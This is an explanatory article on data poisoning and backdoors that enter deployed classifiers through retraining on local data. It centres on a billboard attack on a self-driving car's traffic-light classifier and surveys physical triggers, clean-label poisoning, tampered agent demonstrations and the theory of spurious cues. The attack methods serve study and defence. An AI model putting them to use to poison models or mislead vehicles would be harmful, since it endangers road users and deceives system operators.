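# How retraining a deployed model on local data can install a backdoor through a spurious correlation

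## Retraining after deployment, spurious cues and backdoors

A deployed machine-learning model often receives data unlike the data it was trained on, and its operators respond by retraining it on examples from its new setting. Retraining means any update to a deployed model's weights using newly collected data. The weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine the model's output for a given input. Retraining usually restores accuracy, but the model can also learn to treat incidental features of the new setting as evidence. Such a learned rule is called a backdoor when someone can produce the feature at will and so steer the model's output.

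Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photographs or messages into classes. A classifier learns from examples with labels, the right answers that a person or an automated process has attached to them. So for every kind of retraining, it matters where both the inputs and the labels come from.

### Distribution shift and the ways of updating a model

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that learned to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs. It makes more mistakes when it has to recognise them in paintings, which people do without noticing the change.

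The shift can also be gradual. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* by rotating images of handwritten digits four degrees further at each of 15 steps. Without updates, a model's accuracy fell from 99% to 46%. On small colour photographs whose hue changed step by step, accuracy fell from 92% to 74%.

The most common remedy is periodic fine-tuning, in which training resumes from the existing weights and adjusts them slightly using a fresh set of labelled examples. This is much faster than training from scratch. Li and colleagues cite about an hour to fine-tune AlexNet, an early image classifier, compared with more than six days to train it in full. The inputs come from wherever the model is deployed, through cameras, sensors or customers' uploads, and staff or contractors typically label them.

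Online learning updates the model as data arrive, one example or small batch at a time. Users supply the inputs by using the system, and often the labels too, for instance when they mark a message as spam. The operator has little time to inspect the inputs or the labels.

Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of datasets that arrive over time and aims to keep what the model learned from earlier ones. It often uses replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. The suppliers of inputs and labels may change between datasets, for example when a company adds a site or a labelling firm.

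Domain adaptation adjusts a model trained in one setting to work in another. If someone labels examples from the new setting, it differs little from fine-tuning. Often the new examples have no labels, so the method either brings the model's internal representations of old and new inputs closer together or trains the model on pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions used in place of true labels.

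These categories overlap, and a continual learner may use fine-tuning at each step. Security depends on who controls the inputs and who controls the labels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives two cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Detectors that guard industrial plants often need retraining on operating data because the plant's signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the operator collects that data can train the detector to miss real attacks. With malware classifiers, anyone can submit files to the platforms that collect suspicious software, but antivirus signatures or other external methods determine the labels, so the attacker can supply inputs but cannot choose their labels.

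### Core features and spurious cues

A core feature, such as the colour of a traffic light, is a property of the input that is relevant to the label in every environment. A spurious cue matches the label in the retraining data but may not elsewhere. In a common example, nearly all waterbirds in a set of photographs appear against water and nearly all landbirds against land. A classifier can score well on these photographs by using the background, but it will then misclassify a duck on a lawn as a landbird.

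Liu and colleagues express the difference in conditional probabilities. Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for its label and $P_e$ for probabilities within an environment $e$. A core feature $C(X)$ has the same relation to the label in any two environments:

$$P_{e}(Y \mid C(X)) = P_{e'}(Y \mid C(X)) \quad \text{for every pair } e, e'$$

For a spurious cue $Z(X)$ the equality fails somewhere:

$$P_{e}(Y \mid Z(X)) \neq P_{e'}(Y \mid Z(X)) \quad \text{for at least one pair } e, e'$$

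They add that the core feature must predict the label about as well as the whole input would, which rules out trivial features such as a property that every image shares. As an invented example, suppose 95 of every 100 local photographs with a water background show waterbirds. The probability of "waterbird" given water is then 0.95, but at another site it might be 0.5. The probability given the shape of the beak and feet is the same at both sites.

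In the usual account of distribution shift, a spurious cue holds in the original training data and fails once the model is in use. When the operator instead retrains the model on local data, the cue holds at the deployment site, so a test on held-out local examples will look fine. The correlation breaks later, when the surroundings change or somebody puts the cue where it does not belong.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead defines spurious correlations relative to the task. A correlation between the label and an input feature is spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect. Such correlations either exist in the world, as with waterbirds and water, or come from data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. A model that bases its decisions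 on a spurious correlation has learned a shortcut.

A cue that has never failed would count as a core feature under the formula but not under the task-based definition. This difference hardly matters for security, because anyone who can place the cue at will can create an environment in which it fails. Neither definition implies that a model will use the cue. That depends partly on how easy the cue is to learn and how reliable it is, compared with the core feature.

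### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means changing the data a model learns from to change how it behaves. Some poisoning makes the model worse overall, which operators can usually see in their ordinary accuracy figures. Other poisoning targets a few chosen inputs. A backdoor, unlike either of these, is a learned rule that is activated by a trigger, which can be a pattern, object or phrase. Someone who controls the trigger can change the model's output, while its behaviour without the trigger looks normal.

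*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a very simple trigger. The experimenters stamped a white 3×3-pixel square into the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen training images and changed the labels of those images to one fixed class, at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. A word can also be a trigger. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe favourable film comments that contain the trigger word "mb" and are labelled "negative". A model trained on enough of these comments learns to treat "mb" as a sign of a bad review.

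In both examples the attacker falsifies labels, which researchers call dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct and a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but they are based on more realistic assumptions about what an attacker can do.

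Training works by lowering a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. Li and colleagues write the loss for a backdoored model as a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta)$$

$$L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,:\,y \neq y_t}\big[\ell\big(y_t,\, F_\theta(\text{patch}(x))\big)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $F_\theta$ for the model and $\alpha$ for the poisoned share of the data. The function $\text{patch}(x)$ adds the trigger to an input $x$, $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a single wrong answer. The loss $L_{\text{clean}}$ falls as the model gets more ordinary inputs right, and $L_{\text{trigger}}$ falls as the model gives the attacker's label to more triggered inputs from other classes.

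Ordinary training on poisoned data minimizes this sum even if nobody writes the formula into the training code. If an operator trains on 1,000 images, 100 of which carry the trigger and the attacker's label, the average loss over the whole set is this sum with $\alpha = 0.1$. Since the two parts concern different inputs, a large enough model can bring both close to zero, so a backdoor need not visibly reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues started from backdoors made by poisoning a tenth of the initial training data. These worked on at least 99% of triggered inputs and left normal accuracy unchanged.

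The only change to $L_{\text{trigger}}$ in the clean-label case is that the patched inputs come from the target class. A patched picture of a ship still shows a ship, so the model can classify it correctly from the core feature alone and may never need the trigger. This is probably a large part of why clean-label attacks need more examples.

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues leave out inputs that truly belong to the target class. If these were included, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% when there are ten equally common classes.

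Researchers also need to report clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, alongside the attack success rate, because a defence that ruins the model can lower that rate too. They often omit clean accuracy. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. For defences from AI conferences, about 65% had a reported attack success rate and 48% had a reported clean accuracy. For those from security conferences, the shares were about 80% and 39%.

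### Triggers as cues under someone's control

The white square fits the definition of a spurious cue exactly. In the poisoned data, which Liu and colleagues treat as an environment $e_p$ of its own, every example with a trigger carries the target label:

$$P_{e_p}(Y=y_t \mid \text{trigger}) = 1$$

In an ordinary environment $e_r$ the trigger has no bearing on the label. A white square in the corner of a photograph leaves the chance of each class where it was, at 0.1 for ten equally common classes. So

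$$P_{e_p}(Y \mid \text{trigger}) \neq P_{e_r}(Y \mid \text{trigger})$$

which is the inequality for a spurious cue, with the trigger in the place of $Z(X)$. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* arrives at the same point from the data-gathering side: a trigger is an extra input feature, and its correlation with the target label exists because an adversary distorted the sample on purpose. He and colleagues had already built a defence for text classifiers on this idea.

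A spurious cue becomes a trigger when someone can produce it while the model is in use. A sticker, for example, is easier to carry around than a water background. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only class of attack that requires control of both the training data and the inputs the model later receives. But if the cue got into the retraining data by accident, an attacker doesn't need to control that data and only has to notice the cue and reproduce it.

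The equivalence covers only backdoors that enter through data. Someone who edits a model's weights or architecture can install a trigger that never correlated with anything in a dataset. Liu and colleagues mention that backdoors can also enter through the model or its code, but their formal definition deals with data poisoning.

### What an attacker may control

Papers differ considerably in how much control they assume an attacker has. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats as standard an attacker who controls the training data, the training process or both, such as someone who publishes a poisoned dataset or a contractor who trains a model for a client and returns it with a backdoor. *SCR* (2026) assumes a less powerful attacker, who contributes data and can change some images and, where the attack requires it, their labels, but has no influence on the model or the training,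 though an attacker can have even less control than that.

| Under the attacker's control | Source of the labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings only | The operator, an outside process or the model itself | Stickers on stop signs that later turn up in training images |
| Inputs | The operator or an outside process | Files submitted to a malware-collecting platform |
| Inputs and labels | The attacker, for the poisoned share | A white square plus a false label |
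| Weights | Whoever trains the model, possibly the attacker | A contractor who returns a backdoored model |

An attacker who controls only the surroundings has the weakest position in the table. This attacker cannot choose which recordings the operator keeps or write labels, and may never see the model. The stop-sign example comes from Abad and colleagues, who place it in their most restrictive scenario.

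It also appears to be the least studied. NIST lists six attacker capabilities (control of training data, model, test data, labels and source code, and query access), and control of the surroundings is not among them. Abad and colleagues found that work on defences largely overlooks clean-label attacks, which include planting an object whenever the operator labels the data honestly. This evidence is indirect, since neither work set out to count studies of this case.

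An attacker can also tamper with digital surroundings. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) examines AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through web pages and software tools. A developer has a strong "teacher" model perform tasks, records its actions and fine-tunes another model on the recordings. An attacker who alters a web page or a tool's output can induce the teacher to produce poisoned demonstrations without touching the training files. In the experiment, tampering at a rate of 5% put 200 poisoned samples into a set of 4,000. Because the teacher's actions serve as the labels, an attacker who controls only the surroundings can also influence the labels. Putting a sticker on a stop sign doesn't allow this as long as a person does the labelling.

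## The traffic-light experiment: a classifier retrained in a second town

In the short paper *Bait and Switch* (2020), Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a traffic-light classifier for a self-driving car to test how much damage an attacker can do by controlling only the car's surroundings. The attacker uses a set of billboards along the road.

### How the experiment worked

The classifier was a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network with 18 layers. Its accuracy was 99.57% in the simulated town where Patel and colleagues trained it, but only 65.51% in a second simulated town. An operator who saw that drop would want to retrain the model, and fine-tuning it on correctly labelled images from the second town raised its accuracy there to 98.25%.

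The attack takes place while the car collects those images. Billboards stand beside some or all of the town's 37 traffic lights, and each billboard shows a different picture for each state of its light. The lights work normally, the images are genuine, and the people who label them record each light's true state. After the operator retrains the model, the attacker swaps the pictures, so the one that used to appear beside a red light now appears beside a light in another state.

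Write $Y$ for the state of the light and $Z=k$ for the picture that accompanied state $k$ during data collection. At a light with a billboard, the relation between the two reverses completely:

$$\text{during collection: } P(Y=k \mid Z=k)=1 \qquad\quad \text{after the swap: } P(Y=k \mid Z=k)=0$$

The picture is therefore a spurious cue that predicts the correct label perfectly until the attacker chooses to break the correlation. The colour of the lamp remains a core feature.

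Patel and colleagues call the update online fine-tuning, but because people label the images first, it is closer to periodic fine-tuning than to updating a model after each image.

### Accuracy after the swap

Patel and colleagues varied the number of lights that had billboards during data collection:

| Lights with billboards in the retraining data | Share of the 37 lights | Accuracy after the swap |
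|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean retraining, no swap) | 0% | 98.25% |
| 3 | 8% | 77% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% |

By placing billboards at nine lights, the attacker cancels the whole benefit of retraining. The retrained model scores 64%, slightly below the 65.51% it scored before retraining.

The loss of accuracy is far from proportional to the number of billboards. The first three lower accuracy by about 21 percentage points, while doubling the number from nine to 18 lowers it by only two more. Accuracy then falls by another 28 points when every light has a billboard. A likely reason for this last drop is that, with 18 billboards, the retraining data still contain 19 lights that the model can classify only from the lamp. With 37, the picture is always present and always predicts the correct label, so nothing in the new data penalises a model for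 ignoring the lamp.

The swap did less harm at lights that had no billboard during training. The model may have partly learned the pictures together with their settings, such as a particular billboard at a particular junction. If so, an attacker would get the best results by returning to the same places, which is easy enough with a fixed billboard.

Even with all 37 billboards in place, the model had not stopped looking at the lamp altogether. If it had followed only the pictures, and every picture now pointed to a wrong state, it would have scored close to 0%. Suppose instead that it follows the picture on a share $q$ of the images and gets those wrong, and reads the lamp on the rest as accurately as the cleanly retrained model does. Then

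$$(1-q)\times 0.9825 = 0.3389, \quad\text{so}\quad q \approx 0.66$$

On this simple account, the picture determines the model's answer for about two images in three. Other accounts fit equally well. For example, if there were three equally common states and the conflict between lamp and picture left the model guessing, it would score about 33%.

Accuracy under the swap also doesn't measure how well a poisoned model does without billboards. The model may read the lamp as well as before but give the picture more weight, or it may have lost some of its ability to read the lamp. If it has lost some of that ability, removing the billboards would cause errors too, and the operator might notice the fault without a swap.

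Patel and colleagues also tried retraining only the last layers of the network, which operators often do because it takes little compute and few examples. The early layers, which pick out edges, colours and shapes, stay as they were. Freezing most of the network in this way may not prevent a backdoor, because the frozen layers still process the whole image, including the billboard, and the last layers can attach weight to anything those layers pick out. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues fine-tuned only the last two layers of their face-recognition networks and still installed backdoors that worked on more than 90% of triggered images in most cases.

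### Why local test images would not show the fault

Suppose the operator collects 1,000 images in the second town and randomly sets aside 200 to test the retrained model. Those 200 come from the same streets and weeks as the other 800, and their billboards also show the matching pictures. A model will do well on the test whether it relies on the lamp or the pictures. It may even score higher if it relies on the pictures, because a large, bright picture is easier to make out than a distant lamp.

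Setting aside more images doesn't help, and setting aside whole junctions helps only if some of them have no billboards. Because all 37 lights have billboards, no image from the second town can distinguish the two models. Old images from the first town contain no billboards, so they would expose a model that had forgotten how to read the lamp, but not one that follows the picture whenever there is one and reads the lamp otherwise. To find that model, the operator needs images in which the lamp and the picture disagree, so they must already suspect the billboards.

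### Whether this is a backdoor

In the broad sense, a backdoor lets whoever controls the trigger change the model's output. Wenger and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the model gives every input containing the trigger the same label, chosen by the attacker. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the term "availability attack" for poisoning that makes a model worse overall.

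Judged by its reported results, *Bait and Switch* describes an availability attack. Patel and colleagues measured lost accuracy and described their aim as degrading the system. But an ordinary availability attack does damage as soon as the model goes into use, while the damage here starts only when somebody changes the pictures. Backdoors are dangerous because of this delay and the control it gives the attacker.

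A backdoor trigger can be in plain view, as the billboards are. Researchers have used sunglasses and traffic cones. More importantly, the billboards are everywhere in the second town, whereas a typical trigger is rare. The operator seldom meets a rare trigger in testing, so "normal behaviour" usually means behaviour without it. In the second town, it has to mean behaviour when the billboard pictures match the lamps. The trigger is therefore a mismatch between picture and lamp rather than an object.

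The lack of a single chosen output is a more serious objection. Each picture could be a trigger for its own state, so that showing the "green" picture beside a red light would make the model answer "green". The attacker would then have one backdoor per state. Accuracy figures cannot confirm this, because they don't show which wrong answer the model gave. If every swapped picture corresponded to a wrong state, the attack success rate with 37 billboards was at most 66.11%, the share of images the model got wrong. The type of error also matters on the road, because mistaking red for green is much worse than the reverse.

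The billboards probably count as a backdoor under the broad definition but not under the narrower one, at least judging by the lost accuracy. The practical weakness is the same either way, although an attacker who wants a particular car to run a particular red light needs more than *Bait and Switch* demonstrated.

The attack is also an unusual kind of clean-label poisoning. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that attackers who leave labels correct normally engineer the trigger to disturb the model's internal representation of the image. The billboards don't need this engineering because the model misclassifies about a third of the second town's images before retraining, so relying on a picture that always matches the label immediately reduces its errors.

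### Ordinary objects as triggers

Researchers had tried physical triggers on a small scale before 2020. Wenger and colleagues mention a network that had learned to react to a digital yellow square and then misread a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it. They also mention a test with glasses and sunglasses on a small set of images, which gave mixed results.

Their own study was much larger. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the 3,205 photographs, 2,670 showed a trigger. They trained face-recognition models on data in which a quarter of the images showed someone wearing the chosen object and were labelled with a false name. Unlike the billboard attacker, this attacker has to falsify labels.

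With a network called VGG16, six of the seven objects produced the attacker's chosen name in 98–100% of test photographs, and accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 98% or more. Results on two other networks were mostly similar, though white tape produced the chosen name in only 81% of photographs on one of them. Earrings, the seventh object, succeeded in only 69% of photographs on VGG16 and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs to 92%.

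The earrings failed because they sit off the face. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved them onto the face, the success rate rose to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%, and moving a bandana off lowered its rate from 98% to 72%. The models had learned to rely on the middle of the face much more than on its edges.

This finding matters for the billboards because they stand beside the traffic light, not on it. A classifier that receives the whole street scene can learn from them. Many systems could instead classify only a small crop around the lamp, so a billboard would have to stand very close to the light to appear in the image. The 34% accuracy in *Bait and Switch* is therefore weak evidence of how a system that crops its images tightly would perform.

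Wenger and colleagues also tested two weaker attackers. The first could supply images for only ten of 75 people and poisoned a quarter of those images. Sunglasses still worked every time, dots 85% of the time and white tape 68%. The second digitally pasted sunglasses or a bandana onto existing photographs, and the backdoors worked about as well with the real objects as with the pasted ones. An attacker may therefore not need to stage real scenes for the training data.

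Four defences designed for digital triggers did badly against the real objects. Two that look for poisoned training images found only 41–54% of them on average. Wenger and colleagues think this is because real objects resemble things the network already represents. Photographs with the trigger activate many of the same neurons as ordinary ones, so they don't stand out. A billboard on a street would presumably be hard to detect for the same reason.

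### Later tests on vehicles

Later work has used physical objects on the road as triggers, though usually only during the attack itself. Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) used common objects such as traffic cones to make lane-detection models mark the lane incorrectly, which can send a car off the road or into the opposite lane. They tested the attack on public datasets and physical autonomous vehicles.

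Wu, Liu and colleagues painted traffic signs with fluorescent ink that is invisible until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it, in *FRBAT*, presented in 2026. They had trained their models on images with a digital version of the glowing pattern and a false label, at a poisoning rate of 5%. Outdoors at night, the attack succeeded in 90–100% of trials at up to three metres. At four metres the success rate fell to 50% at some angles, and they report daytime results only up to two metres. A moving car would need to recognise a sign from much further away.

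Two other studies target LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In *MOBA* (2026), Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues chose titanium dioxide to coat the trigger because it scatters the pulses strongly at many angles. They simulated its reflections in the training data, altered the labels to match, and reported a 93.5% success rate. *Mirage* (2026) is closer to the billboard attack because its attacker leaves all labels and object outlines correct. The trigger is a patch that makes the detector misclassify the object it is on. This attacker still has to insert poisoned samples into the dataset, for example by compromising the data collection.

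A trigger can also be a movement. In *BADControl* (2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues attacked the simple controllers that turn a driving plan into braking and steering. Engineers tune these controllers on recorded driving data, and small changes to the recordings can make a controller overreact to disturbances at one frequency. The attacker then drives nearby, speeding up and slowing down at that frequency. With adaptive cruise control, this caused a crash every time when the controller had the backdoor and never when it didn't.

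These attackers differ in what they must change before the model is trained:

| Work | What the attacker changes | Labels in the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| *Bait and Switch* | The street in front of the camera | Correct |
| Wenger and colleagues | Photographs added to the dataset | False |
| Wu and colleagues | Image files | False |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | LiDAR files and their labels | False |
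| *Mirage* | Samples added to the dataset | Correct |
| Burbano and colleagues | Recorded driving data | None used |

*CIS-BA* (2025) describes an attacker who works for an outside labelling firm and can change labels but not images, the opposite of the billboard case. Of these attacks, only the one in *Bait and Switch* changes neither the files nor the labelling.

### How strong the evidence is

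*Bait and Switch* shows that the mechanism can work, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the attack would work on real streets. The experiment used one small network and two simulated towns, and it tested no defence. In a simulation, the billboards can change at exactly the right moment and stay clean and visible. A real attacker would need digital billboards that follow the timing of the lights at enough junctions to matter, for as long as the operator collects data. The attack would also depend on nobody questioning why the advertisements change with the traffic lights.

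Billboards can also mislead a driving system that nobody has poisoned. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and slowed down, and it examines how attackers could alter printed advertisements to mislead driver-assistance systems. A test of planted billboards on real roads would therefore need a control, a cleanly retrained model tested on the same swapped pictures. Otherwise some of the lost accuracy might come from the pictures rather than the retraining.

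*Natural Adversaries* (2024) cites at least two other papers on billboards by the four researchers who wrote *Bait and Switch*. Judging by their titles, both concern attacks on a system already in use, without poisoning its training. A limited search found no later work by the group on the retraining attack and no replication of it on real roads in 2026 or earlier. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a review, reported no known real incident of someone poisoning an autonomous vehicle's training data.

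## Why training takes up the cue

Training gives more weight to a cue that reduces the model's errors on the retraining data, even if the cue stops matching the label later. How much weight the cue gains depends on how reliable it is compared with the core feature and on how the model is trained.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and the results come from arithmetic, not an experiment. Suppose two classes are equally common. After a distribution shift, the core feature points to the right class on 80% of the new images, and a local cue does so on 95%. Within each class, their errors are independent.

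Let $C$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to the class the core feature points to, let $Z$ be the same for the cue, and let $Y$ be the true class. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of how much likelier one class is than the other:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=+1\mid C,Z)}{P(Y=-1\mid C,Z)} = C\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} + Z\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 1.39\,C + 2.94\,Z$$

A classifier that adds up weighted features reaches these weights if it minimizes the usual loss on enough data. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the classifier follows the cue whenever the two features disagree, so in effect it ignores the core feature. If the core feature were right 99% of the time, its weight would be $\ln 99 = 4.60$, and the classifier would follow it instead of the cue.

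| Core feature is right | Accuracy on local validation data | Accuracy with the cue removed | Accuracy with the cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 95% | 80% | 0% |
| 99% of the time | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The cue in the second row still has a weight of 2.94, even though it never changes the answer. Two independent cues of this kind would have a combined weight of 5.89, enough to override the core feature. Real images also vary in quality. A traffic light may be easy to read in most images but nearly invisible in fog, where a single cue could determine the answer.

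The weight depends on how reliable the cue is when present, not on how often it appears. Suppose the cue is present on only a share $r$ of the images, equally often in both classes, and $Z=0$ on the rest. Its weight is then

$$\ln\frac{P(Z=+1\mid Y=+1)}{P(Z=+1\mid Y=-1)} = \ln\frac{0.95\,r}{0.05\,r} = \ln 19 = 2.94$$

and $r$ cancels. If the core feature is right 80% of the time and the cue appears on a tenth of the images, accuracy on local data is 81.5%, so the cue barely affects the overall figure. Anyone who shows the classifier a reversed cue still gets a wrong answer every time, which is how a backdoor with a rare trigger behaves.

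How often a cue appears does matter in practice, because data and training time are limited. If a cue appears on ten images out of 1,000, those ten give a poor estimate of its reliability and contribute only a small part of each weight update. A rare cue therefore takes longer to learn, but it can still do a lot of damage, as three billboards did in the traffic-light experiment.

Those billboards always matched the label during data collection. When a cue has no exceptions, the odds in its favour are infinite, so no finite weight is best and its weight keeps growing as long as training continues. In this simple model, the cue would eventually outweigh any core feature that is sometimes wrong.

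### When the core feature would be enough

Networks often use the cue even when the core feature is always right, although the same arithmetic suggests that they should not need it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using tasks they made as easy as possible. In these tasks, the core feature fully determines the label in every environment, the cue has only two values, and within a class the cue is unrelated to the other details of the input. Their theory covers linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as in the example above.

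In the simplest such task, the core feature equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the cue is $+B$ or $-B$, usually with the same sign as the label. This gives four kinds of example. Nagarajan and colleagues consider the max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In this task, the classifier ignores the cue completely, however strong the correlation, as long as there are some exceptions.

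If there are no exceptions, only two kinds of example remain, and a short calculation gives weights of $1/(1+B^2)$ for the core feature and $B/(1+B^2)$ for the cue. When someone reverses the cue, the score of an example whose true label is $+1$ becomes

$$\frac{1-B^2}{1+B^2}$$

This is negative when $B$ is greater than 1, so the model relies more on whichever feature has the larger numerical value. Loosely speaking, a cue that registers strongly in the input, such as a big, bright billboard, has an advantage over a faint core feature even when both are perfectly reliable.

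Networks also use cues that have exceptions, which the four-point task doesn't explain. Nagarajan and colleagues found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

### Geometric skew

Geometric skew arises because real examples differ in difficulty. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to images of handwritten digits, fitting more images required larger weights. They suspect this is because bigger datasets contain more rare and difficult examples, but they take the pattern as given without proving why it occurs.

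A cue divides the training data into a majority that it matches and a minority that it doesn't. To classify all the examples from the core feature alone, the classifier needs weights of total size $\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$. For the minority alone it needs only $\lVert w_{\text{min}} \rVert$, which is smaller because there are fewer examples to fit. The classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the cue for most of the majority and the core feature for the minority. Call the ratio of the two sizes $\kappa = \lVert w_{\text{min}} \rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$. With cue values of $\pm 1$, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the cue's weight $w_Z$ satisfies

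$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_Z \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.01, the cue's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, which turns a correct score of 1 into a wrong one of $-0.6$ or lower. If $\kappa$ is 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25, and the same reversal leaves the score at 0.5 or more, still correct. Between these values of $\kappa$ the bounds are loose. At $\kappa = 0.25$, for example, they allow any weight from 0 to 3.

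Experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues fit this account. They trained a max-margin classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, adding a cue that correlated with the label in the training data and reversing it at test time. Accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the training correlation. On small colour photographs with an added line, a ResNet lost about 10% or more of its accuracy when they changed the correlation between the line's colour and the class.

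Another experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues suggests a risk in training on data from a single place. Most of the training pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no correlation between tint and animal. When every test picture was greenish, accuracy fell by about 20% or more. They traced the drop to a subtler correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. An operator who checks whether visible features correlate with the labels could easily miss this kind of correlation.

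### Statistical skew

Statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. If a share $p$ of the examples have a cue that matches the label, the first steps push the cue's weight up in proportion to

$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B$$

For $p = 0.95$ this is $0.9B$, so the cue gains weight straight away. In the four-point task that weight should eventually disappear relative to the core feature's weight. But as the model improves, its loss falls and its updates shrink, so the correction is extremely slow. After training for a time $t$, the cue's influence relative to the core feature's is at most proportional to

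$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

The numerator is the cue's log-odds, the same quantity as in the worked example. The denominator grows so slowly that halving this bound requires squaring the training time, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000 units.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated statistical skew in neural networks by comparing two training sets. For the control set, they made two copies of every image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it, so the cue was useless for predicting the label. For the second set, they duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new examples to separate, so the geometry stays the same and only the proportions change. Networks trained on the second set relied more on the cue than those trained on the control set, both for handwritten digits and for colour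 photographs.

This probably matters for retraining on video. A camera stopped at one junction records hundreds of nearly identical frames, all showing the same billboard. These frames add almost no information about traffic lights, but they increase the share of updates that push the model towards relying on the billboard.

### Which feature a network learns first

Unlike a linear classifier, which is given its features, a neural network has to learn them, and some are easier to learn than others. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this for a two-layer network. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, which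 usually equals the label, and the rest are noise.

Training begins from small random weights and uses stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which computes each update from a fresh batch of examples. It then goes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the cue takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output, so that the two reinforce each other.
2. The cue's weights then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR can multiply at a similar rate, but they get a much smaller start, by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. For inputs of 10,000 numbers, that is a factor of 100.
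3. Once the cue gives confident, correct answers on most examples, those examples produce hardly any updates. The cue's growth slows, and the XOR rule stops growing almost entirely because few errors remain to drive it.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that for large $d$ the network becomes almost 100% accurate where the cue matches the label and almost 0% accurate where it doesn't. This happens even with enough training for the network to have learned XOR had the cue been absent. The core feature predicts the label perfectly here, so the network fails only because the cue is easier to learn and reduces the errors first.

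The full proof applies only when the cue is nearly perfect, with a share of exceptions that shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. For weaker cues, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified analysis of one neuron. In the simulations with enough exceptions, the network later learned XOR, but only some neurons handled it while others continued to respond to the cue.

In the one-neuron analysis, the cue alone first pushes the network's score to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is again its log-odds. The core feature then grows at the rate

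$$R = 2p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

until it overtakes the cue. Putting numbers into the formula shows how much the exceptions matter. The times below assume a starting strength of 0.01 for the core feature and are in units of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, the size of each step.

| Examples that contradict the cue | Growth rate of the core feature | Time until it overtakes the cue |
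|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.280 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

Reducing the exceptions from 5% to 0.1% makes the core feature take about 22 times longer to catch up with the cue. An attacker who controls the cue precisely can leave very few exceptions, so the operator may well stop training long before that happens.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a simple condition for when the cue leads early in training:

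$$\beta_Z\,(2p-1) > \beta_C$$

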